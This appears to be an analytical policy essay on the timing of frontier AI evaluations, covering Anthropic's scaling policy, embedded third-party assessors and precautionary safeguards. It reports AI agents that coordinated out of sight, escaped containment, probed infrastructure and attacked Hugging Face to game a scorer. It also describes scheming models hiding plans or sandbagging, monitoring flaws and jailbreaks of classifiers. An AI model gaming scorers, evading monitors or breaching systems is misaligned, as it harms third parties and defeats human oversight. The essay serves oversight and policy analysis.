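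A Risk Report contains more than the old assessment did. For each model it covers, Anthropic must present the test results, the safeguards in place and an argument that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also review cases where it departed from the safeguards it had described, and decisions to start using powerful models internally between reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, which goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body.

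Publishing the reasoning in one place gives outsiders something definite to review. METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low". It added that more evidence had appeared since. It also asked for larger staff surveys and for indicators that would give earlier notice of a change in the pace of research.

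Between Risk Reports, Anthropic relies on off-cycle updates. Under version 3.0, it had to discuss any newly released model that was significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report. It refined this rule in version 3.3, and under version 3.4 it compares the new model with all models whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards. If a system card in April covers a large increase in capability, a similar model released in May needs no second discussion. However, a superficial analysis in a system card can raise the threshold for the next update as much as a thorough one in a Risk Report.

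The scope for internal models has narrowed as well. Version 3.0 covered an internal model if it posed significant added risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 counts only risks from misalignment and automated research. Presumably Anthropic doubts that its own staff will build weapons with a model. But the report could now omit an internal model that was much better at designing pathogens, and a thief might steal that model.

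Since July, a report also describes the company as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would let it be more thorough without having to add late changes at short notice. The report published on 14 August covered the period to 15 July. Zvi observed that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. With six months between reports and a month's lag, the newest report can be up to seven months out of date.

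The biggest loss is the requirement to run a full set of tests after a measured amount of progress. Version 2.2 set out when an assessment was due, how soon it should end and what to do if the results were unclear. Version 3 requires evidence, "including evaluations", but has no rule about when Anthropic must gather it or how large a campaign must be. The company could meet a reporting date mostly with old results. Its system cards show that it still tests its releases extensively, but if it stopped, readers would have fewer commitments in the policy to hold it to.

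Opinions on this trade differ. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the added transparency and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also noted that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their rules. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counted the periodic reports among the parts that matter most, but called the document a plan of action that the company could change at any time. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the earlier policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

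In November, Anthropic was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### The evaluation that finished three days late

The best evidence of how a fixed date works inside a company comes from Anthropic's first year under its policy. The original version, from September 2023, allowed at most three months between rounds of evaluation. In October 2024 the company reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished the latest evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said its teams had used the extra time to improve elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

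On a charitable reading, the company found that its rule was making the tests worse and fixed it. If a campaign takes a month, moving from a three-month to a six-month schedule cuts the share of a team's time spent running tests from a third to a sixth, which leaves more time to build better ones. Anthropic says in the policy's changelog that the shorter cadence forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over comprehensive testing and better methods. The review also found that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

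A less charitable reading is that Anthropic added three months to the interval between campaigns because it had missed a deadline by three days. It could instead have allowed short extensions with a published reason, or hired more testers. Haste may not have caused the worst gaps, since asking a model to reason step by step takes little time, and a checklist might have helped more than a longer interval. The new rule was also vaguer, since Anthropic could decide after a preliminary assessment that no campaign was necessary.

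Both readings have some merit. The case for a longer interval is plausible, because people who do a difficult job every three months have little time to get better at it. But Anthropic announced the remedy together with the review, so there was no evidence yet that more time would produce better tests. The case also doesn't explain why the limit had to become less definite, since a hard deadline of six months would have given the testers the same relief.

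The episode also weakens the claim that outsiders can check whether a developer has met a fixed date. They learned of the overrun because Anthropic reported it, since outsiders can't see when a company finishes an internal evaluation any more than they can see the result. The public can check a deadline only if the developer has to publish something by that date, and the Risk Reports are an improvement in this respect. In its policy, Anthropic now also promises a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures.

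The overrun was also the least dangerous problem in the review. Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk, but a three-day delay to a routine evaluation is almost certainly not going to hide a dangerous ability, as missing elicitation can. A rule about dates makes late tests easy to spot but does not reveal weak ones, so it also needs a rule about what the tests must contain.

### Jumps between dates

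Supporters of capability triggers object that, under a calendar, a jump in capability in February may go untested until a campaign in June. A rule tied to releases requires testing before a model is sold, but not before the developer uses it internally.

Defenders can reply that a date sets the longest permitted gap and developers can test sooner, as under the EU Code and Anthropic's off-cycle updates. This is a good answer, but somebody must still notice the jump and judge it significant, which fixed dates were meant to avoid. Anthropic's 30 days for an internal model begin only when the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, so taking two months to decide that would not make it late.

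A steady speed-up causes a different problem, because a fixed interval then allows more growth between campaigns. At the earlier example rate of 15x a year, effective compute grows about fourfold in six months. If the pace of progress doubles, in Anthropic's sense that one year brings as much as two did before, effective compute grows about fifteenfold in six months. Keeping the growth between campaigns at fourfold would then require a three-month interval, the limit that Anthropic gave up in 2024. METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled came from benchmarks on well-specified tasks, so it can't be converted directly into effective compute. But an interval chosen in 2024 clearly allows more progress between campaigns in late 2026 than it did when it was chosen.

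A developer could review the interval between campaigns once a year and shorten it if progress has sped up. The dates would stay fixed within each year, so testers could still plan around them, and the company would have to defend its choice of interval in public. Errors in the measured rate of progress would matter less than under a pure capability trigger, because they would change the interval by weeks and could not cancel a campaign.

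### The rush before a launch

Tying evaluations to releases can also encourage hurried testing. Once a developer has told customers when a model will arrive, each delay in training shortens the time left for testing. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern. By the end of testing, the developer has also spent heavily on the launch, so a tester who finds something worrying then is asking for an expensive delay.

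One remedy is a rule that forbids release until outside evaluators have had the final version for 20 business days, in line with the voluntary standard. If training slipped by a week, the launch would slip too. But a company that launched a model every five weeks, or 25 business days, and gave each one a 20-day outside evaluation would have evaluators at work four-fifths of the time. That would be hard to staff, and wasteful for small updates. Companies could avoid some of this work by reusing earlier results, as the EU Code permits, provided that somebody checks whether the new model is really similar to the old one.

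Another remedy is to separate the largest tests from launches. A developer could run its human trials every spring and autumn on its best available model, and use the results to interpret smaller tests before each release. Periodic deadlines can also make teams rush, as the 2024 review shows, but a late trial would not delay a product.

Neither remedy helps if the harm comes before the launch. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November 2026 requiring companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they begin training it or using it internally. Regulators could then block the training itself. Outsiders could still check the date if they were told when training began, but it would fall months before there was a finished model to test.

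## The view that testing should run throughout training and internal use

Supporters of testing throughout development want more than the early assessment Amodei proposed, because a developer keeps changing a model for months and its staff use the model long before customers do. Researchers at METR, the research institute GovAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, have made the most detailed case for this.

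### Harm before release

A model can harm its developer and outsiders before release, as soon as somebody gives it tools. Developers let models work inside the company as agents with little supervision. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper, that these agents may have fewer guardrails than the public version. They may also have access to the company's code and model weights, and be able to start training runs. An agent pursuing goals its developer never intended could sabotage work or pass on its faults to the next model.

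The other part of the case concerns scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions from its developers. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a schemer can pass a test of the final checkpoint only if it times its actions well enough to do nothing flagrant while people are watching, and if its reasoning is too obscure for developers to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A model might still write out its plans in plain words halfway through training but learn to leave them out by the end.

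Apollo thinks schemers are much easier to catch during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. Some evidence suggests that related traits change a lot within a training run. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 voiced suspicion of being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one phase of training and in more than 20% later. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model able to deceive and to recognise a test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. A larger final campaign would do little about this, because the model could behave well throughout.

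### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model never intended for release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the model could do, and it had intended each agent to work in isolation.

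Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*.

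Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents couldn't solve. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Hugging Face inferred that the attackers wanted to steal the answers. METR's team, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

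The first message dates from 12 May, during a training run. Agents gained unauthorised access to the internet on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around then. But the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't realise what the agents had been doing. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its evaluations. Agents had set up a new message board by 8 July, and the main attack began on 11 July, 60 days after the first message. OpenAI's own alert came eight days later, after Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion.

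OpenAI then reviewed its training records and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its infrastructure had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. It believes the communication came from training agents to work in teams, and that rewards during training strengthened the probing. This is the best evidence that the behaviour arose well before the evaluation, but it comes from OpenAI alone. METR's team looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and the earlier training incidents were outside its scope.

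### Whether a final test could have caught it

Apollo Research claimed at the end of September that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught incidents like this one, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, since the first warnings came while the model was still in training. OpenAI also had no plans to release the model, so a rule tied to releases would never have required a campaign on it.

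But a test of a single checkpoint can detect this kind of behaviour if it is designed to. After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a model it calls Hacker-Opus, yet the same checkpoint was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

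GPT-5.6 Sol is another test of Apollo's claim, because agents running that model also took part in the incident and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes an assessment of the model dated 9 July, two days before the main attack. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That finding may well be correct, since the other models might have behaved just as badly, and Apollo was looking for deception and sabotage rather than hundreds of agents cheating together. Still, the assessment would not have led readers to expect the incident.

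The attack happened during a capability evaluation, so running more evaluations under the same conditions would have given the agents more chances to escape. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. But the monitors it had in July weren't running on these evaluations.

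*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The case therefore supports watching models closely throughout development, with someone ready to stop them, much more than it supports running large capability campaigns more often.

### What to examine at each stage

Apollo's training-run assessment has three parts, each requiring more trust from the developer than an ordinary test. The simplest part tests intermediate checkpoints for traits such as seeking power or pretending to accept training. The developer can run these tests itself and return the results, or let evaluators question the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers the second option because evaluators can then follow up on surprising results.

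A data inspection covers the examples, practice tasks and rewards used to train the model. A checkpoint test can show that a model schemes when given Apollo's questions, but only the training records can show whether it also schemed during training and was rewarded for it. Because developers guard these records closely, Apollo suggests that they start with two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and share only the data used between them.

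In a process review, the developer logs what it saw during training and how it responded. For example, it might notice a model planning to cheat and train the model on examples of more innocent reasoning. That is a sensible response, but doing it twenty times may teach the model to hide its plans. The log would let an outsider see how often the developer did this, although Apollo says nobody yet knows how many times is too many.

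The AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested testing at other points too, including when a model in training passes the best earlier model on general benchmarks. The table combines AISI's proposals with GovAI's.

| Stage | What evaluators examine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Checkpoints, training data and rewards, and the developer's log of its interventions | Apollo Research |
| When a model passes the previous best | General capability benchmarks | AISI |
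| During internal use | What agents can reach, whether they can escape their sandboxes, and whether monitors catch harmful actions in time | Charnock and colleagues |
| Before release | The final checkpoint, usually through remote access | Charnock and colleagues |
| After release | Samples of real use for misaligned behaviour | Charnock and colleagues |
| After a significant change | Effects of new tools, fine-tuning or outside advances | AISI |

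None of these proposals would require an uplift trial for every checkpoint. GovAI's paper keeps the campaign before release and mentions tests of dangerous capabilities only as a possible extension of its scheme. The proposals most strongly support running parts of large campaigns sooner. An agent can hack other systems on its first day of internal use, so a developer has good reason to finish its cybersecurity tests, under strict containment, before staff start using the model widely. Trials with biology novices can more reasonably wait until shortly before release, if the model is well protected against theft.

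### GovAI's seven design questions

Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues examine seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Many areas, from monitoring to the security of model files | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what they can do, and model alignment |
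| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | At the developer's choice, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
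| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, before work begins |
| What to publish | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where to take serious concerns | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, the board, or government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, found two flaws that an evaluator with only remote access to the model would have had little chance of finding. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The first flaw was in how the system labelled agents' activity, and METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The second was a bug that left some agents unmonitored,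 which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of hearing about it.

That was a short engagement, and its findings will become less useful as Anthropic changes its systems. A continuous team could test each fix and retest the systems after every change. It could also start investigating an incident without first negotiating access. In a series of campaigns, evaluators have to prepare again each time, and no outsiders are watching between campaigns.

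Quarterly reports would not be fast enough on their own. Only 60 days passed between the first message and the attack on Hugging Face, so one report could have appeared just before 12 May and the next after the attack. Protection would have to come from what the evaluators and the developer did between reports.

Continuous testing also lacks the natural end of a campaign, when somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough. Apollo Research's proposal can supply such a decision point by having embedded evaluators check specific claims and report on them publicly. The claims would come from a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular step. A developer might claim that no checkpoint in a training run pretended to cooperate in order to protect a badly misaligned goal. Evaluators could examine the confidential records and publish only whether the claim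 held up. Their work would lead to a decision if the developer had agreed not to continue without that confirmation.

The risk is that a developer makes claims that are true but too narrow. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of one category of traffic escaped its monitoring. An evaluator could have confirmed that figure without learning that the monitors didn't cover the evaluations in which the July attack began. Under GovAI's broader approach, evaluators get any relevant information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse, which makes such a gap easier to find. The two proposals work best together, with evaluators free to challenge the list of claims as well as the evidence for them.

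### Who decides to stop

Under GovAI's scheme, evaluators would advise the developer, which would decide what to do. They would report their findings to a senior employee formally responsible for the company's response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, evaluators would also report to a government, but only the gravest concerns that the company had failed to address.

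Charnock and colleagues do not specify which findings should start this process. This is a serious omission, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp them. In that case, a rule that named unauthorised internet access during training as grounds for escalation would have helped more than another layer of oversight.

OpenAI has since set a much faster rule for its own staff. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff on duty should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. A board cannot act in 30 minutes, so an embedded team would be most useful if it received the same alerts and could see how staff responded.

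### What developers have promised and begun

Anthropic made the firmest promise in September 2026. Amodei committed the company, whatever its competitors did, to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits them to much less.

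The embedded work that GovAI could cite was much more modest. METR's three weeks at Anthropic and the six days at OpenAI both came before these promises, and neither was meant to be permanent. METR's later study of the pace of progress at Anthropic was also temporary. A continuous team that publishes every quarter would be new.

OpenAI now requires monitors that read a model's reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the July attack, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs and evaluations. It restarted the run on 28 August. This is close to requiring a safety case before training continues, except that OpenAI both supplied the evidence and judged it.

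### Whether continuous work spreads evaluators too thin

Few organisations can do this work, and a continuous presence would take up a lot of their time. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. Placing two evaluators at each of five AI developers would take ten people working all year. The same ten people could instead run thirty month-long campaigns a year with four people on each, which is six campaigns per developer.

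A single investigation can also be demanding. METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. It had so much material to read that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents it described as often unreliable, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, which is a reason to send scarce experts where the danger is greatest.

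GovAI replies that a resident team avoids having to set up each visit and can investigate new problems quickly. It accepts periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events, where there are too few evaluators for continuous work. The choice depends on how fast a developer's internal systems change. If they change every week, six campaigns a year will leave many changes untested. But two resident evaluators can't replace a properly staffed trial of whether a model can help a novice grow a virus. A small resident team therefore makes sense at the few companies with the most capable internal agents, as long as it doesn't use up the people needed for large campaigns.

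### Whether embedded evaluators stay independent

People who work beside a company's staff for months may come to see things as the company does. They also depend on it for access. METR was unusually frank about this after its work at OpenAI. It accepted computing credits but no payment. Even so, its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they said this had affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond a basic description of the work. METR's summary says that, apart from cases noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

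GovAI's paper suggests several safeguards. Evaluators could rotate between companies, disclose conflicts of interest, and wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed. Colleagues who were not embedded could review their findings. Some evaluators already have such rules. Apollo Research, for example, excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

These measures address money and familiarity better than they address the fear of losing access, and rotation requires each new evaluator to learn the company's systems from scratch. A contract that barred the developer from ending it early over an unfavourable report would address that fear more directly. GovAI's proposed limit on redactions would also help, since the developer could remove sensitive details but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

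### What an early checkpoint can show

Later training can reduce a fault that evaluators find in an early checkpoint. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the released version. The released version schemed half as often in a setting where it had no particular goal, but there was no significant change when testers gave it a strong goal. Apollo had advised against deploying the early version, and later said it was unsure whether that advice had been too cautious.

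Tests of early checkpoints can also understate what the finished model can do, because a model usually becomes more capable as training continues. A developer that found no dangerous hacking ability halfway through a run would still have to test the finished model.

Apollo replies that early results show how a trait developed, even when they predict the final model poorly. If scheming rises and then disappears, evaluators know to ask why. The halving in Opus 4 could mean that Anthropic fixed the problem or that the model had learned when to hide it. Testing the released version again might not settle the question, but inspecting the training between the two versions could help. The early version also matters in its own right if staff are already using it.

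This reply is persuasive about what to look for, but the methods are still immature. Apollo concedes that nobody has yet seen a real schemer emerge, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. Redwood Research has published an argument that current evidence does not strongly support the reliability of alignment assessments. If evaluators repeat an unreliable test on twenty checkpoints, they may get the same wrong answer twenty times. Apollo's plan to start with small pilots, which can run alongside training without delaying a release, suits such immature methods better than requiring a clean record across checkpoints before release.

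## The view that large capability campaigns should give way to tests of safeguards

The first three views are about finding out in time whether a model can do something dangerous. Supporters of the fourth think developers already know enough about some dangers to act. If a model can probably help a novice make a known biological weapon, they argue, another month of capability tests won't make it safe to sell without safeguards. They think the developer should assume the model has the capability and spend that month trying to break its own safeguards.

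The disagreement depends on what a developer claims when it releases a model. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do a dangerous task and runs large campaigns to support that claim. In a safeguard argument, it accepts that the model may be able to do the task, but claims that filters, monitoring and security will keep people from using the model for it. A campaign can support an inability argument only while the model keeps failing the tests.

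Wrongly assuming that a model has a dangerous capability is also a much less serious mistake than wrongly concluding that it is harmless, as long as safeguards are fairly cheap. A developer that makes the first mistake will annoy some legitimate biologists and pay for filters it didn't need. A developer that makes the second may sell expert help with weapons to anyone who pays.

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Models were already close to experts on tests only months old. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview could correct 75% of the errors in the benchmark's laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. But Lawrence Chan of METR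 thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on tests of safeguards instead.

### Claude Opus 4 and the tests that followed

Anthropic made the change in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. After its previous model, it had decided to apply them to the next one regardless, partly because it expected the first version of the safeguards to need debugging.

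Anthropic still ran a full capability campaign, including an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 would mean significant additional risk. The Opus 4 ratio was below both thresholds, but Anthropic judged it too close to them to rule out the danger.

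That caution was justified, because the trial was too small to be conclusive. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. The ratio would be about 5.3 if the true score without the model were 12%, and about 1.7 if it were 38%.

The other tests were also inconclusive. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 that would have caused alarm, but Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. The campaign was more useful for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4. Sonnet 4's uplift ratio was 1.70, and Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-3.

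Much of the new effort went into classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block help with biological weapons. Testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past all the defences. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for them before launch, on an older model guarded by the new classifiers, and kept the bounty open afterwards. The testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it identified fixes for them. It expected to patch later discoveries within days or weeks.

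With the safeguards in place, Anthropic could test its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, much more lightly. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports only automated tests, mostly to confirm that the model was well below the next level, ASL-4. In biology, that level concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming and asked no government partners for new tests. The model was only slightly better than Opus 4, so the old fourfold rule would not have required a campaign either.

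The contents list of a later Anthropic system card shows where the human testing went.

| Biology test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Later card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on acquiring a weapon | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Expert red-teaming for ASL-3 | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Long virology tasks, LAB-Bench and evasion of DNA screening | Yes | Yes | Listed |
| Creative and computational biology for ASL-4 | Yes | Yes | Listed |
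| Expert red-teaming for ASL-4 | Yes | No | Listed |
| Uplift trial for ASL-4 | No | No | Listed |

Anthropic kept the cheap tests. It had stopped using the expensive ones, which involve people, to test whether a model could help a novice, but it still used them to test whether a model could help more capable attackers. This is a narrower change than giving up large capability campaigns.

### OpenAI's precautions in biology and cybersecurity

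OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company treated the model as having High biological capability, defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

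The safeguards included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised both the precaution and the extensive external red-teaming. OpenAI was therefore still testing, but it no longer waited for a clear result before acting. It took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model.

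In February 2026, OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to launch as High in that area. Cybersecurity campaigns continued because models could still reach the higher "Critical" level. The deeper assessment of Astra in August, which ended with a Critical rating, came about seven months after OpenAI had begun to assume High. In biology, the GPT-6.2 card still includes tests for High as well as Critical, more than a year after OpenAI first assumed High as a precaution. Supporters of this view might reasonably question the tests for High, which can show whether a model is improving but are unlikely to change its safeguards.

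### Sabotage reports for automated research

In February 2026, Anthropic extended the approach to risks from the models themselves. Its policy then had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to argue that it had identified and mitigated the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

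Anthropic still assessed whether its models could do research, but no longer relied on those assessments alone. It had already cut back some of them for Opus 4.1, skipping one of its two sets of AI research tasks and its survey of how staff used the model. The precaution looks sensible in hindsight, since by November the company said it had met a later version of the threshold.

Testing safeguards against sabotage is harder than testing a biology filter, because the attacker is the model itself. In the control evaluations that Redwood Research develops, people play the attacker. They work out how a hostile model might get around the company's defences, then test whether the model could carry out the plan. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring for a similar purpose, and found flaws that would have mattered whether or not Opus 4.6 was above the threshold.

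### Trials that finish too late

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. It also said such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

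The employee who led the rewrite of the policy made the same complaint in his own essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk ASL-3 guarded against was high. At the late 2026 rate of one release every five weeks, Anthropic would publish about eight new models or pairs of models in nine months. If effective compute grew 15x a year, it would rise more than sevenfold in that time.

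This argument is strong against trials meant to clear a model for release. If a trial finds that novices gain nothing from a model, that result is weak evidence about a successor with seven times the effective compute. But if the trial finds a large benefit, the successor can probably provide it too, so the result is useful even if it arrives late. A late trial can also help evaluators interpret cheaper tests. Developers therefore have good reason to keep running some slow trials, as long as they don't delay safeguards while waiting for the results.

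### What a capability evaluation can establish

Evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. If a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. If it fails, they may not have found the right prompt, tools or training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that extra effort can't fully remove this imbalance.

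Their best example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of memory error in software. At first it exploited 5% of the errors. When researchers at Google's Project Naptime gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer that relied on the first figure would have underestimated the model's ability by a factor of about 14.

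Barnett and Thiergart allow one partial exception. Evaluators could in principle show that a model adds little to the risk of misuse if they were better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous work out of it, for example by using a version that never refuses or by training the model on the dangerous task. However, anyone who stole the model could do the same, so the result depends on good security. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out a model's full ability. They also doubt that the exception can cover a model acting on its own goals, since it might have abilities that no evaluator had found, or fail a test on purpose.

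They are equally doubtful about using today's tests to forecast the next model's abilities. A safety buffer works only if some milder, measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one. Testing more often can help if the gap between them is smaller than expected, but even very frequent tests will give no warning if one improvement produces both abilities together.

This is a good reason to put safeguards in place before a test shows they are needed, but a weaker reason to trust them, because tests of safeguards have the same problem. If a hundred experts fail to find a universal jailbreak, one may still exist. Barnett and Thiergart themselves want developers to set conservative limits and halt development when a model reaches one, at least until the developers can make a more principled case for safety. They warn that commercial pressure will otherwise lead to quick and incomplete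 fixes.

Developers can watch for new jailbreaks of their filters in real use and patch them, whereas they can't take back knowledge that a model has already given to an attacker. But patching protects only the traffic that the filters cover. It would not help if someone stole the model, or if the company left the filters off, as Anthropic did for its contractors.

### Why higher thresholds still need campaigns

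Critics of this view reply that assuming a model has reached one capability level does not show whether it has reached the next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept a separate threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. When Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, it was still relying on the older argument that the model lacked the capability. The expert exercise for Mythos 5.2 also shows that the company still thought large biology tests were worth running.

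Developers also need to know what a model can do to choose its safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic's policy mainly addressed misuse by individuals and small teams with little expertise. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommended that the industry make models hard to misuse even for well-staffed, well-funded attackers, and it planned to extend its own filters to more kinds of request. To do that, it has to find out which requests to add. If a model's most dangerous skill is designing new pathogens, a filter trained to block recipes for known ones may not block requests for help with new designs.

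Even a jailbreak test needs some measure of capability, because testers can't tell whether a jailbreak is dangerous without seeing how well the jailbroken model works. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make a model much less competent, and it considers those unlikely to help an attacker.

The most important difficulty is that a developer can't simply assume a model is dangerous when the matching safeguards would stop its business. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 as a precaution because it found the burden reasonable. Under its old policy, declaring that a model had reached the next biological threshold would have required a pause or slowdown, according to the employee who led the policy's rewrite. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. In such cases, a developer needs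 good evidence of what the model can do, preferably from people who aren't under the same pressure.

### How often to test under this view

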